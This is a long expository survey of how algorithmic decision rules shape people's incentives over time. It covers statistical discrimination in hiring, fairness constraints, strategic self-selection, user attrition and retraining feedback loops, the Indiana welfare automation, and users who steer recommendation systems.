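Employers and workers both do better in the lenient state, as Coate and Loury prove for their model in general. In this example, though, about two-thirds of the workers' gain goes to unqualified people who get the job anyway. No employer can reach the lenient state alone, because workers don't know which employer they will meet. A single lenient employer among many doesn't change their decision to qualify, so it only loses 0.33 per applicant.

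Two groups with the same abilities and the same costs of becoming qualified can end up in different states if employers can tell them apart. Employers would then be right that fewer members of one group are qualified, but wrong to attribute this to the group's abilities. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) points out that in Coate and Loury's model, one group could move to the better state without harming the other. Later models drop this assumption by making the groups' wages depend on each other.

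An employer large enough to influence workers' decisions could escape self-fulfilling expectations by itself. In *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024) prove that an employer who anticipates workers' responses in Coate and Loury's model earns at least as much as one who only reacts, and that more workers become qualified. If the test separates qualified from unqualified people well, the difference between groups also nearly vanishes. But in their simulations of a more elaborate labor market, anticipation generally lowered workers' total welfare and did not appreciably change discrimination.

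### Requiring equal hiring rates

Coate and Loury find that temporarily requiring employers to accept both groups at the same rate can end self-fulfilling expectations about who is qualified, but it can also make things worse.

Suppose a minority of 20% is stuck in the strict state above while the majority is in the lenient one. Employers accept 79% of the majority. To match this rate for the minority, as the rule requires, they have to accept every unclear result and 22% of the failures. Accepting unclear results triples the incentive to qualify, and accepting failures only partly offsets this, so the gap rises from 0.1 to 0.23. As more of the minority qualify, employers need to accept fewer failures, and the qualified share approaches 30%. This share passes the dividing line in the first round, so employers would stay lenient even if the government then dropped the rule.

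Now suppose the test is better. Qualified workers pass 60% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result, while unqualified workers fail 70% of the time. Employers gain 2 from a good hire and lose 5 on a bad one. In the lenient state 70% of workers are then qualified, and in the strict state 60% are. If a minority of 5% starts in the strict state, the same requirement lowers its qualified share from 60% to 30%. Accepting unclear results now adds little to the incentive to qualify, and employers also have to hire a quarter of those who fail, which reduces the gap to 0.53. Fewer people then qualify, so employers must hire still more of those who fail, and the cycle repeats. Coate and Loury call this outcome *patronizing*, because employers hold the minority to a lower standard and so confirm their low opinion of it.

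As a rough guide, Coate and Loury expect equal hiring rates to work when the test reveals little or when the average worker would not find it worthwhile to qualify even under the best incentives. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) tested both the good outcome and the patronizing one in the laboratory. The good outcome was easy to reproduce, but where the theory predicted the patronizing one, participants invested more than predicted. This is some reason to think the patronizing outcome is less of a danger in practice, though a laboratory game leaves out most of what makes qualifying hard.

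Employers could instead treat applicants with equal test results equally. In both examples this ends the trap, because the majority is large enough to keep employers lenient toward everyone. Coate and Loury doubt that a regulator could enforce this rule, since outsiders rarely see everything an employer relies on. Enforcement is probably easier when an algorithm makes the decision and an auditor can inspect its inputs.

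They generally prefer paying disadvantaged workers who get the better job to paying the employers who hire them. A payment to workers makes qualifying more attractive at any standard, while a payment to employers lowers the standard. With the first test, an employer who receives between 0.5 and 1 for each minority hire accepts workers with unclear results, and the minority escapes the low expectations. Above 1, the employer also accepts those who fail, and nobody has a reason to qualify. A payment to workers is safer, but a government may find it hard to make it large enough. It would have to exceed 10.6, more than the job itself is worth to the workers, because under the strict rule a qualified worker has only a 10% chance of collecting it.

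### When the same feature means different things

Coate and Loury assume that qualified people from both groups get similar test results. Liu and colleagues drop this assumption. Letters of recommendation, for example, often describe competent men and women differently, so a rule that is accurate for one group's letters may be inaccurate for the other's.

Suppose each group has its own perfect rule, but each rule misjudges 30% of the other group's qualified members and 30% of its unqualified ones. If b is 8 and costs again run from 0 to 10, 80% of the group that the rule fits become qualified. The gap is only 0.4 for the other group, so 32% become qualified. Under a compromise rule that misjudges 15% of each group, 56% of each group would become qualified.

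The compromise doesn't last. Suppose the groups are equally large and the employer gains more from a good hire than it loses from a bad one. The employer then earns most by fitting its rule to whichever group has more qualified people, so a slight imbalance grows until 80% of one group and 32% of the other are qualified. Either group can end up ahead. If the employer loses more from a bad hire than it gains from a good one, it fits the rule to the group with fewer qualified people, to reject more of the unqualified. That group then overtakes the other, the employer switches rules, and the two groups keep changing places.

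Separate rules solve this problem, since both groups then reach 80%. But separate rules also kept the minority trapped in Coate and Loury's model. Using group membership helps when the same features mean different things in different groups and a good rule exists for each. When no rule can judge a group accurately, using group membership may subject a group with few qualified members to a stricter rule than it would face if everyone were judged by the same one.

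Liu and colleagues illustrate the second case with 301,536 credit scores from 2003, where the scores of people who repaid and people who defaulted overlap heavily. When they assumed that the costs of becoming creditworthy were spread evenly, separate rules raised the share of White and Asian borrowers who qualified and lowered it for Black and Hispanic borrowers, in each case by less than three percentage points. When they assumed costs that created several stable states, the effects were much larger and depended on how many people were qualified at the start.

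Subsidizing qualification for one group was more reliable. It usually raised that group's long-run share of qualified people under either kind of rule, although large subsidies for Black borrowers lowered the shares of other groups. With separate rules, a very large subsidy set off a cycle, and the average share of qualified Black borrowers fell. Liu and colleagues prove that a subsidy creates a better state, but they don't prove that people will reach it. The simulations took only the distributions of features from the scores, so they can't show how real borrowers would respond.

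### When acceptance changes the person

In the models so far, people look at the decision rule and choose whether to qualify. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, consider what happens after the decision. Acceptance may help people improve, which lets a designer build a series of tests where passing one helps people pass the next. It may also weaken their motivation, since they already have what they wanted. The paper describes the net effect with four probabilities of being qualified in the next round, one for each combination of current qualification and decision.

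The table gives invented probabilities for two populations. For simplicity, it assumes that qualified and unqualified people are equally likely to be accepted.

| | Leg-up is stronger | Loss of motivation is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| *Chance of being qualified next time* | | |
| Unqualified and rejected | 10% | 50% |
| Unqualified and accepted | 50% | 10% |
| Qualified and rejected | 50% | 90% |
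| Qualified and accepted | 90% | 50% |
| *Long-run share qualified* | | |
| If 20% are accepted | 30% | 70% |
| If 60% are accepted | 57% | 43% |

Accepting more people therefore helps one population and harms the other, so the same fairness rule can have opposite effects. Zhang and colleagues study two rules. *Demographic parity* requires equal acceptance rates for both groups, and *equal opportunity* requires equal acceptance rates among their qualified members. When the groups have the same features but respond differently to decisions, both rules lead the decision-maker to accept more of the less qualified group. They prove that this narrows the difference in qualification if the benefit of being accepted outweighs the loss of motivation, and widens it if the loss of motivation is greater.

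In one of their random examples with a strong leg-up, the long-run difference was 61 percentage points without a fairness rule, 49 with equal opportunity and 36 with demographic parity. In one with a strong loss of motivation, it was 18 points without a rule, 21 with equal opportunity and 28 with demographic parity. Equal opportunity changed the difference less in both examples, so it would be the safer choice for a decision-maker who doesn't know which effect is stronger.

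The results change again if the groups respond alike but have different features. If the leg-up is strong and the decision-maker gains enough from good decisions relative to its losses from bad ones, equal opportunity always narrows the gap in qualification. Demographic parity may narrow the gap or put the other group behind, though in Zhang and colleagues' examples such reversals were smaller than a tenth of a percentage point. If both groups would have ended up equally qualified without a fairness rule, imposing one makes them unequal.

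Zhang and colleagues also simulated lending with credit-score data in which 34% of African American and 76% of white borrowers repaid at the start. Under their assumption of a strong leg-up, demographic parity generally brought the groups closer together than equal opportunity did, and equal opportunity sometimes widened the difference. In a second simulation, which used records of 5,278 defendants from COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, the long-run rate of reoffending sometimes kept alternating between two values. Both simulations started from real data and used assumed probabilities for everything afterward. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are extremely hard to measure.

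The probabilities in Zhang and colleagues' model also stay the same whatever the decision rule, an assumption that *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) criticizes in research on long-term fairness. A rejected person is as likely to improve when the threshold is far out of reach as when she has just missed it, so the discouragement that drives Coate and Loury's trap can't arise.

A fairer rule can benefit the decision-maker too. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) considers people from a disadvantaged group on whom a lender would just break even. If accepting them makes them less costly to the lender later than rejecting them would, giving fairness too little weight leaves the lender worse off and the outcome no fairer. This holds for a kind of fairness that never lowers any group's acceptance rate. But a lender that measures its success by the accuracy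 of its decisions may also gain when people become less qualified, presumably because clearly unqualified people are easier to judge. A gain for the decision-maker therefore doesn't prove that the arrangement is positive-sum.

### If people can hide that they are unqualified

In these models, people can't fake being qualified. A worker who doesn't become qualified gets the features of an unqualified person. The first hiring example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose an unqualified worker can pay 1 to make sure her result is unclear rather than a failure, perhaps by rehearsing interview answers.

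Under the lenient rule, faking now guarantees her the job at a cost of 1, so she becomes qualified only if doing so costs her less than 1. The share of qualified workers falls from 30% to 10%, and everybody else fakes. The test results look better because nobody fails, whereas 21% of applicants used to. Employers notice the problem only when their new hires turn out badly, at a loss of 0.6 per applicant. They then become strict, and the lenient state is no longer available.

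The lenient state survives only if faking costs more than 2.7. Below that, so many unqualified people have unclear results that employers do better to reject everyone with such a result. The strict state is unaffected because this kind of faking can't produce a pass. If it could, a pass would no longer prove that someone is qualified, and the reward for qualifying could disappear.

Fairness rules can also backfire because of faking, since a lower threshold for a disadvantaged group can lead some of its members to fake qualifications instead of improving. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh argue that this can happen even if both groups now find improving and faking equally hard, and differ only in how qualified they were initially.

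Manipulation can also restore the incentive to qualify. Suppose only qualified workers could pay 1 to turn an unclear result into a pass, for example by hiring someone to present their real experience better. Qualifying would then be worth 9 even under the strict rule, and 90% of workers would do it. Whether manipulation destroys or restores the incentive depends on whether it helps unqualified people more than qualified ones.

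## People who stop applying or leave

Workers in the hiring models can choose not to become qualified, but they all apply, so the employer sees everyone. In practice, some people never apply because the decision they are likely to get isn't worth the effort of applying. Others leave after the system has treated them badly. Both groups are missing from the data on which the decision-maker trains its next rule, unlike people who stay in the system without trying to qualify.

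### Deciding whether to apply

*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies a firm that screens job candidates with an algorithm. Candidates who apply and pass the screening take an accurate but costly test, such as a trial period, and the firm hires those who prove qualified. Candidates can't change their features, and they don't know whether they would pass the screening or whether they are qualified. They do know the screening's *precision*, which the firm publishes for each group of similar candidates. Precision is the share of those who pass in a group who are qualified.

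Suppose Ana is considering a job worth b = 10 to her, and the trial period would cost her 7 in lost earnings. If she passes the screening, she can expect to gain 10 times the precision for her group, minus 7. She therefore applies only if the precision is at least 70%. In general, a person applies when

precision for her group ≥ cost of the test / b.

Ana's chance of passing the screening doesn't affect whether she applies, because a candidate who fails it loses nothing. It would matter if applying took effort, such as filling in a long form or doing an interview with an AI system. Everyone in a group has the same information and makes the same choice, so if the precision for Ana's group is 65%, even its best-qualified members don't apply.

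Candidates can be better off under a less precise classifier. In an example from Horowitz and colleagues with 15 candidates, the test costs half of b. One classifier passes 10 people, of whom 7 are qualified, and another passes all 15, of whom 10 are qualified. Precision falls from 70% to 67%, but if b is 10, the candidates' total gain rises from 20 to 25.

### Classifiers that choose their own applicants

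A firm wants to judge its applicants accurately, but its classifier also determines who applies. Horowitz and colleagues compare firms that differ in how aware they are of this effect.

A naive firm trains its classifier on the whole population and ignores how the classifier affects who applies. A more sophisticated firm keeps the same scores but adjusts the threshold. A higher threshold usually raises precision, so groups start to apply one after another as the threshold rises. The scores determine the order, and the firm can choose only how many groups apply.

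A fully strategic firm accounts for people's responses when it trains its rule. If it can adjust the rule for each group separately, it can keep away any group whose share of qualified people is too low for its members to apply without screening. For example, it can pass everybody in the group, which lowers the precision to the group's overall share of qualified people, so its members stop applying. If every group is in this position, only the group that is easiest to judge still applies under the most accurate rule.

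Horowitz and colleagues consider two ways to limit this power. The firm could be required to train the classifier without data on group membership, or to pass the same share of every group. With equal pass rates, a group's precision depends on its share of qualified people, so the firm can no longer choose which group to favor. If 40% of one group and 20% of an equally large group are qualified, and overall precision is 60%, then precision is 80% for the first group and 40% for the second. At a test cost of 7, only the first group applies. A subsidy of 3 would lead the second group to apply under this classifier, but the firm could respond by changing the classifier. With a subsidy of 5, the test would cost the second group only 2, and they would apply even if the firm passed everyone.

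Horowitz and colleagues tested these approaches on two public datasets, one with four racial groups and the other with ten occupational groups. They took people's features from the data and simulated their decisions about whether to apply. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data, with the cost of the test set at 70% of b.

| Firm's approach | Accuracy, racial groups | Groups applying (of 4) | Accuracy, occupations | Groups applying (of 10) |
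|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 85.2% | 3.0 | 80.9% | 5.4 |
| Adjusts the threshold | 87.4% | 2.1 | 90.0% | 1.5 |
| Fully strategic | 91.1% | 1.1 | 90.1% | 1.8 |
| Strategic, without group data | 86.0% | 2.5 | 87.9% | 6.7 |
| Strategic, with equal pass rates | 86.5% | 0.6 | 87.3% | 0.9 |

The fully strategic firm was the most accurate in both datasets, largely because it had few groups to judge. Equal pass rates didn't bring people back. An average below 1 means that nobody applied in some splits. Removing the group data worked better, and with the occupational groups it produced higher accuracy and more applicants than the naive approach. Ignoring people's responses can also hurt everyone. When the test cost 80% of b, the naive classifier for the occupational groups attracted no applicants in any split.

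The strategic firm gains by shrinking its pool because it cares about average accuracy, so it loses nothing when a qualified person stays away. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that this fits markets with few jobs and many good candidates. A bank that earns money on every repaid loan, or an employer short of staff, would have a reason to attract more people. The model also assumes that candidates know the precision for their group, which firms rarely publish. People who have to guess it may stay away from a system that would have treated them well.

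### A falling error rate that helps nobody

The other form of exit follows from experience. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give the example of a speech recognizer that often misunderstands people with minority accents. Some of them give up on it, so the company collects less of their speech and the next version may understand them even less well. In the model, the size of each group changes according to

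users next round = users now × share who stay + new users,

and the share who stay falls as the group's average loss rises. The company retrains in every round to minimize the average loss over its current users.

Suppose a service has 70 users from a majority group and 30 from a minority group. It makes errors for 10% of the majority and 40% of the minority, and those users leave. For now, nobody new joins and the company doesn't retrain its model.

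| Rounds completed | Majority users | Minority users | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 19.0% |
| 1 | 63 | 18 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 56.7 | 10.8 | 14.8% |
| 3 | 51.0 | 6.5 | 13.4% |

Saig and Rosenfeld prove that when a fixed classifier serves groups that grow or shrink according to its accuracy on them, the measured error falls in every round, although the service hasn't improved for anyone. In the long run, only the best-served group is left.

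Retraining can make matters worse for the minority. Suppose the company could instead use a rule with errors of 8% for the majority and 45% for the minority. For the original 100 users, this rule is slightly worse, with an average error of 19.1%. For the 81 who remain after one round, its average error is lower, at 16.2% compared with 16.7%. A company that minimizes average error therefore switches to this rule when it retrains, and the minority leaves faster.

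New users keep the minority from disappearing, but the company's measurements still understate the error that newcomers face. If 70 majority and 30 minority users joined in every round under the original rule, the service would settle at 700 majority users and 75 minority users. The minority would make up 30% of newcomers but about 10% of users. The company would measure an error of 12.9%, while the error for newcomers would be 19%.

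A service can drift into this situation even if it starts out fair. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two equally large groups that a single rule could serve well. By chance, the rule sometimes did slightly better for one group, which then contributed more data and so shifted the next rule in its favor. In most runs, accuracy for the other group dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds.

### Training for the people who might leave

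Companies often don't know which users belong to which group, so Hashimoto and colleagues propose *distributionally robust optimization*, which doesn't need this information. It minimizes the worst loss that can result from reweighting the users within a set limit, rather than the average loss. If the limit allows all the weight to fall on any group that makes up at least 20% of users, this worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss of each such group. Keeping it low therefore keeps the loss low for all of these groups.

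In practice, the method ignores users whose loss is below a cutoff η and penalizes the rest by the square of the excess. For a given η, it minimizes the average of

(loss − η)², counting only losses above η.

In the simulation with two groups, this kept accuracy for the worse-served group at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained ten versions, using both the usual method and the robust one on each of five mixtures of the two dialects. They recruited 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person retyped ten tweets in one dialect using one version, rated the experience from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the two groups of users would change over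 time.

For the African-American English tweets, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of participants who said they would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the other dialect. This is better evidence than a simulation that assumes how people respond, but participants only said whether they would stay, after a short paid task. The experiment assigned people to a dialect whether or not they spoke it, so they may have reacted differently from people trying to write in their own words.

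The method is less useful in lending or hiring, and Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using it for loans, criminal justice or admissions. When each decision is either right or wrong, the worst-case reweighting can put all its weight on people the model got wrong, whichever group they belong to. The people it protects may then bear little relation to any group that has suffered discrimination. The method also gives extra weight to anyone with a high loss, including people who deliberately submit misleading data.

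Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, object that correcting the model one round at a time is shortsighted, because a company could serve every group equally well and still lose them all. In the earlier example, if the error rate were 40% for both groups, each would shrink by 40% a round and their shares would never change. Chen and colleagues instead plan a sequence of models meant to bring every group's participation close to 100% in the long run. Their plan did better than the existing methods in simulations, but it depends on a good estimate of how users respond to errors.

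A decision-maker may itself benefit from keeping several groups of users. Saig and Rosenfeld trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs, representing one group, and mirror images, representing another. Accuracy was 93.5% with equal shares of both and 92.6% with only one, because the variety made the classifier more robust. But the equal mixture was unstable. Once one group was slightly larger, the classifier suited that group better, so the group grew until the other disappeared. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that if a company always deploys the most accurate possible classifier for its current users, every stable state has only one group.

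They also show how to keep the mix of groups stable. If a group's target share of users is p* and its current share is p, the company trains its model as if the share were 2p* − p. For example, a group that should make up 50% of users but has fallen to 40% counts as 60% in training. In the simulation, this kept both groups as users. Unlike the robust method, it requires the company to know who belongs to which group.

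Imperfections in real training methods sometimes preserve a mixture of groups without any intervention. In another of Saig and Rosenfeld's experiments, on handwritten digits, many of the labels for each group's most common digits were wrong. Each group's data helped correct the errors in the other's, and neither group drove the other out.

### What a departure tells the decision-maker

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman describes two ways to respond to a disappointing organization. A person can take her business elsewhere, which he calls *exit*, or stay and complain in the hope of improving matters, which he calls *voice*. Economists tend to trust exit, because a firm that loses customers has a reason to do better.

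Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes how people's departures can fail to make an organization improve. When a public school deteriorates, the parents who care most about quality may move their children to private schools. The school then loses the people most likely to explain what was wrong and may have no financial reason to improve. A company that retrains its model on data from current users also loses the data from those who left, which would have revealed the model's errors.

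Whether exit pushes the company to improve therefore depends on what it measures. In the earlier example, the measured error fell from 19% to 13.4% in three rounds, but the number of users fell from 100 to fewer than 58. A team rewarded only for accuracy would count this as progress, even though a company that earns money from each user would notice the loss. An institution may even be glad to see people go. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, Hirschman suggested that those in charge of a "lazy monopoly" may want to give the critics who make them most uncomfortable a way out.

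Online platforms weaken the pressure further. Frey and Schneider (2020) point out in *Effective Voice* that when a user quits one community on a platform in disgust, the platform's owner may benefit, because her departure helps it profile her more accurately for advertisers. Leaving the platform itself is harder when everyone else uses it.

Complaints may not work either if the institution loses nothing when people leave. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats voice as a costly ability to take part in setting policy, which gives members a share of the gains from preventing exit. On this view, people have little bargaining power if there is little to gain from keeping them. The Uber drivers who logged off together to raise fares had more bargaining power than a rejected loan applicant, because the company needed them immediately. Frey and Schneider distinguish complaints, which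 managers can ignore, from *effective voice*, which is binding, as a vote is. For someone rejected by an algorithm, the nearest equivalent is probably an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

### When there is somewhere else to go

Competition can help people whom a service treats badly by giving them an alternative. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models groups of users who shift toward services that make fewer errors for them, while each service retrains on the users it has. Neither step can increase the total loss across all users, so on average people's experience never gets worse. In every stable outcome, apart from ties that a small change would break, each group uses a single service, which specializes in the groups it serves.

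This can rescue a minority that a single provider would neglect, but it doesn't guarantee a good match. The following case is adapted from an example by Dean and colleagues. Three groups make up 45%, 45% and 10% of users, and their ideal settings for a service are 0, 1 and 5. A group's loss is the squared distance between its ideal and the setting of the service it uses. With two services, both of these outcomes are stable:

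| | Best outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Settings of the two services | 0.5 and 5 | 0 and 1.73 |
| Loss of first group (45%) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Loss of second group (45%) | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Loss of third group (10%) | 0 | 10.7 |
| Average loss | 0.23 | 1.31 |

In the worse outcome, the smallest group shares a service with a much larger one, and the larger group pulls the setting away from what the small group wants. The small group's members stay because the other service would be even worse for them. The second group also stays, because moving would raise its loss from 0.53 to 1. Neither service has a reason to change its setting, because each already minimizes the loss of its own users.

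A third service could fix this by specializing in the smallest group. Dean and colleagues show that if a service that serves some group imperfectly splits into two, even a small difference between the halves leads to a lower total loss. They simulated 50 groups and kept adding services this way. The total loss fell, but some groups ended up worse off, because a new competitor can also draw away the users who had kept a service close to those groups' needs.

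In the model, users who give up altogether are customers of a "null" service that never changes. Competition helps them only if some real service becomes better than having none. It also helps little if the rivals all buy the same credit score or screening software, because a person who leaves one gets the same answer from the next.

People in these models want accurate predictions, whereas a borrower who can't repay wants a lender to approve them by mistake. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) studies people who look for whichever lender will accept them. If lenders retrain only on their current applicants, their rules may never settle. A lender that has driven unqualified borrowers away no longer has data on them, so it may relax its rule and attract them again. If lenders also keep learning from past applicants, the process settles, with lenders correctly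 judging everyone who uses them and unqualified people leaving.

In this case, exit helps lenders avoid false acceptances and may spare borrowers a default. But the result assumes that a perfect rule exists and that people know every lender's rule. It also guarantees correct decisions only for people who use a lender. A qualified borrower whom every lender wrongly rejects also stays out of the data, so the lenders may never discover their mistake.

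### Benefit claims in Indiana

People who claim public benefits usually have no other provider. In 2007, Indiana hired IBM to automate much of its welfare offices' work. Online forms and call centers replaced local caseworkers in 59 of the state's 92 counties before performance problems stopped the expansion. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) compared these counties with the others, using records of nearly 3 million recipients. The two groups had followed similar trends before the automation, so the differences that emerged afterward are good evidence of its effects.

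One year after the change, enrollment in the automated counties was 15% lower for food assistance, 24% lower for cash assistance and 4% lower for Medicaid, the public health insurance program. New enrollments fell by similar proportions in all three programs. The dropout rate rose most for cash assistance, where recipients had more chances to lose their benefits because they had to prove their eligibility every six months and report every change in income. It rose least for Medicaid, which usually required proof only once a year.

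The two forms of exit affected different people. People the system kept out when they first applied tended to be less needy, perhaps because dealing with a call center took time they wanted for other things. Those who dropped out when they had to renew tended to have lower incomes, less education and more disabilities. Wu and Meyer point out that an average over both stages would hide this difference.

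Many of these people didn't choose to leave. Operators often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the denial notices didn't identify the mistake. By early 2009, the system had lost nearly 283,000 documents. One woman lost her benefits because she missed an interview while in the hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had called to explain. The enrollment figures therefore combine people who gave up with people whom the system wrongly cut off. They also come from an automated claims process, not a classifier that retrains on its users.

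The case still shows how hard it can be to interpret exit. State officials wanted the new system to reduce fraud and costs, so a smaller caseload could look like success. Indiana canceled the contract in December 2009 and brought back more personal contact with caseworkers. Four years after the automated system ended, Medicaid enrollment in the affected counties was still 2% lower than in the others, so repairing the process had not brought everyone back.

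## Users who change their behaviour to steer a recommendation system

Someone who enjoys a song on a streaming service may still not press "like", because she doesn't want a week of similar songs. She misleads the service about her taste, much as a borrower who rents a stranger's credit record misleads a bank about her reliability. Unlike the borrower, who wants something the bank would refuse if it knew the truth, the listener only wants the service to suit her.

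Lenders and employers try to find out whether an applicant is qualified, but a recommendation platform uses clicks, likes and viewing time to find out what a user prefers. A taste for horror films is no better than a taste for comedies, so the nearest thing to improvement is revealing her true preferences. If the algorithm would misread honest behaviour, manipulating it can be a form of self-defence.

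Personalization also gives each user a reason to think ahead, because her own clicks largely determine what the platform shows her next. A lender's rule, by contrast, barely changes in response to one borrower among thousands.

### A game between a platform and one user

In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) model the relationship between a platform and a user as a game with many rounds. The platform first commits to an algorithm, consisting of a list of user types it can recognize and a method of choosing recommendations for each. The user knows how the algorithm works and decides how she will respond to each recommendation. In every round, the platform recommends something, she responds, and both receive a payoff. The platform then updates its beliefs about her type, giving more weight to the types that best predicted her response.

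A *naive* user does whatever benefits her most in the current round. A *strategic* user predicts what the platform will eventually infer from each way she could behave, then chooses the behaviour that benefits her most in the long run, allowing for the effort of acting unnaturally. The strategic user doesn't discount the future, so the platform can't discourage her by waiting before it uses new data.

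This case adapts an example from Cen and colleagues. Suppose a platform has ten horror films and ten comedies, and Ana likes eight of the horror films and four of the comedies. She gains 1 from watching a film she likes, loses 1 from watching one she dislikes and gets 0 if she ignores a recommendation. The platform earns 1 whenever she watches a film. It sorts users into three types: those who watch only horror, only comedies or both. It recommends films that her apparent type would watch, plus an occasional random film.

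If Ana watches a single comedy, the platform rules out the horror-only type. She can avoid this by ignoring even the comedies she likes.

| Ana's behavior | Platform's conclusion | Recommendations | Share she watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches everything she likes | She watches both | Half horror, half comedy | 60% |
| Ignores all comedies | She watches only horror | Nearly all horror | About 80% |

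Ana fits none of the platform's three user types, so she misleads it into treating her as the type that serves her best. Compared with naive behavior, this benefits both her and the platform, raising each one's payoff per recommendation from 0.6 to about 0.8.

Cen and colleagues prove that in a setting like this the platform never does worse with a strategic user than with a naive one, as long as it keeps the same algorithm. More generally, steering helps the platform when the user's interests are similar enough to its own.

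### Why the data become unreliable

The platform's records become misleading when it wants to change what it recommends. They show that Ana never watches comedies, so the platform would predict that she would stop watching altogether if it dropped horror films. In fact, she would watch 40% of the comedies it recommended.

Cen and colleagues consider a platform that wants to show less toxic content. They prove that the platform may predict that the change will reduce clicks when it would increase them. Users adapt to the new algorithm in ways that their behavior under the old one doesn't reveal, so collecting more data under the old algorithm doesn't correct the error.

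A more detailed model of users doesn't solve the problem either. The platform's prediction of a new algorithm's effect can be badly wrong even if its model can represent almost any pattern of behavior and the new algorithm differs only slightly from the old one. If users were naive, the same platform could predict the effect of a well-behaved new algorithm accurately. However, these are worst-case results, which show that some combination of user and algorithm produces a large error but not how common such combinations are.

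Recognizing more types of user can even reduce the platform's earnings. Ana gets good recommendations because the platform mistakes her for a horror-only viewer. Suppose the platform adds a type that matches her pretended behaviour more closely but leads to recommendations she likes less. She then has to distort her behaviour further to get the recommendations she wants, perhaps by ignoring some horror films too, and the platform loses those clicks.

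A platform might instead look for a signal that users don't think to control, such as how long they pause on each post. Cen and colleagues expect users to find out and start controlling that too.

### TikTok users, Uber drivers and music listeners

Cen and colleagues cite studies in which TikTok users changed how they scrolled after learning that the app used their scrolling to choose videos. They also cite a report on Uber drivers who canceled low-paying rides they would normally have accepted, because they learned that Uber didn't penalize them for it.

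People's behavior under one rule can mislead a company about how they would behave under another. In January 2020, Uber stopped penalizing California drivers for rejecting trips and began showing them what each trip would pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber tests letting some drivers in California set their own fares* (2020). More than a year later, a third of its California drivers were refusing over 80% of requests, according to company figures in Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*. Drivers had presumably accepted many earlier trips only to avoid a penalty, so their acceptances had overstated how much they wanted the work.

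Uber also began to show drivers how many of their last ten requests they had accepted (Uber, *Upcoming changes to the driver app*). Drivers who suspect that a low number will count against them have a new reason to accept trips they don't want. The effect of any one change is hard to isolate, because Uber had made several at once and drivers had become scarce by 2021, according to The Markup's *Uber and Lyft Experiment with Labor Practices Amid Driver Shortage* (2021).

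*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect better, using an experiment with a music player. In it, 657 people listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. They told a third group nothing about the algorithm. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, the second 6.4, and the third roughly halfway between.

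The researchers had also promised half of the participants personal recommendations at the end. Those people liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped three more within the first five seconds, which suggests they were thinking about what they would hear later. But their response to information about the algorithm wasn't detectably stronger, although they had more to gain from using that information. Some participants may have taken the information as a hint about what to do.

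Participants' comments are stronger evidence that some people steer deliberately. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. Others browsed privately or kept several accounts. About 47% reported steering algorithms in everyday life, but this figure is uncertain because the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten attempts.

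### An algorithm that users needn't work around

Lenders can deter manipulation by making it harder. Cen and colleagues propose that recommendation platforms instead reduce what users gain from it. They call a platform *trustworthy* if a user can't do better by steering than by behaving naturally, and if her long-run payoff from behaving naturally reaches some minimum level. The second condition is needed because a platform that recommended only things everybody disliked would also leave users nothing to gain by steering.

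Users may steer a recommendation system for three reasons. The platform may not recognize people like them, it may not know what they want at the moment, or it may respond badly even when it understands them. For example, someone who likes both serious documentaries and silly videos may use the service for only one of them so that it doesn't mistake one mood for the other.

Cen and colleagues' first proposal is to offer several algorithms. They mention Twitter, which let users choose between personalized, chronological and trending feeds. A user can then pick the one that suits her mood instead of hiding some of her tastes. This seems promising as long as one of the options serves her well and her choice in one mood doesn't affect what she gets in another.

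The second proposal is to give users an easy way to tell the platform when it is serving them badly. Their reports would also show which kinds of people the platform fails to recognize. The music experiment gives some reason to doubt this proposal, because a "like" button is already a way to give feedback, and some listeners pressed it for songs they disliked. People will give honest feedback only if the platform responds to it as they want.

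Cen and colleagues don't test either proposal. They acknowledge that a platform may have little reason to earn trust if it profits from steering, hardly needs reliable data or faces little risk that users will leave.

### When people click on things they don't value

So far Ana has known what she wants and acted on it with unlimited patience. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who spend a long time on things they don't value much on reflection. A deliberate part of the mind decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and an impulsive part determines for how long. The platform tries to maximise engagement.

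In one of Shirali's examples, a user wants calm music while she works. She also loves a certain singer, whose songs keep her listening longer but distract her. Other users value the singer more than calm music, and the platform can't at first distinguish between the two kinds of user.

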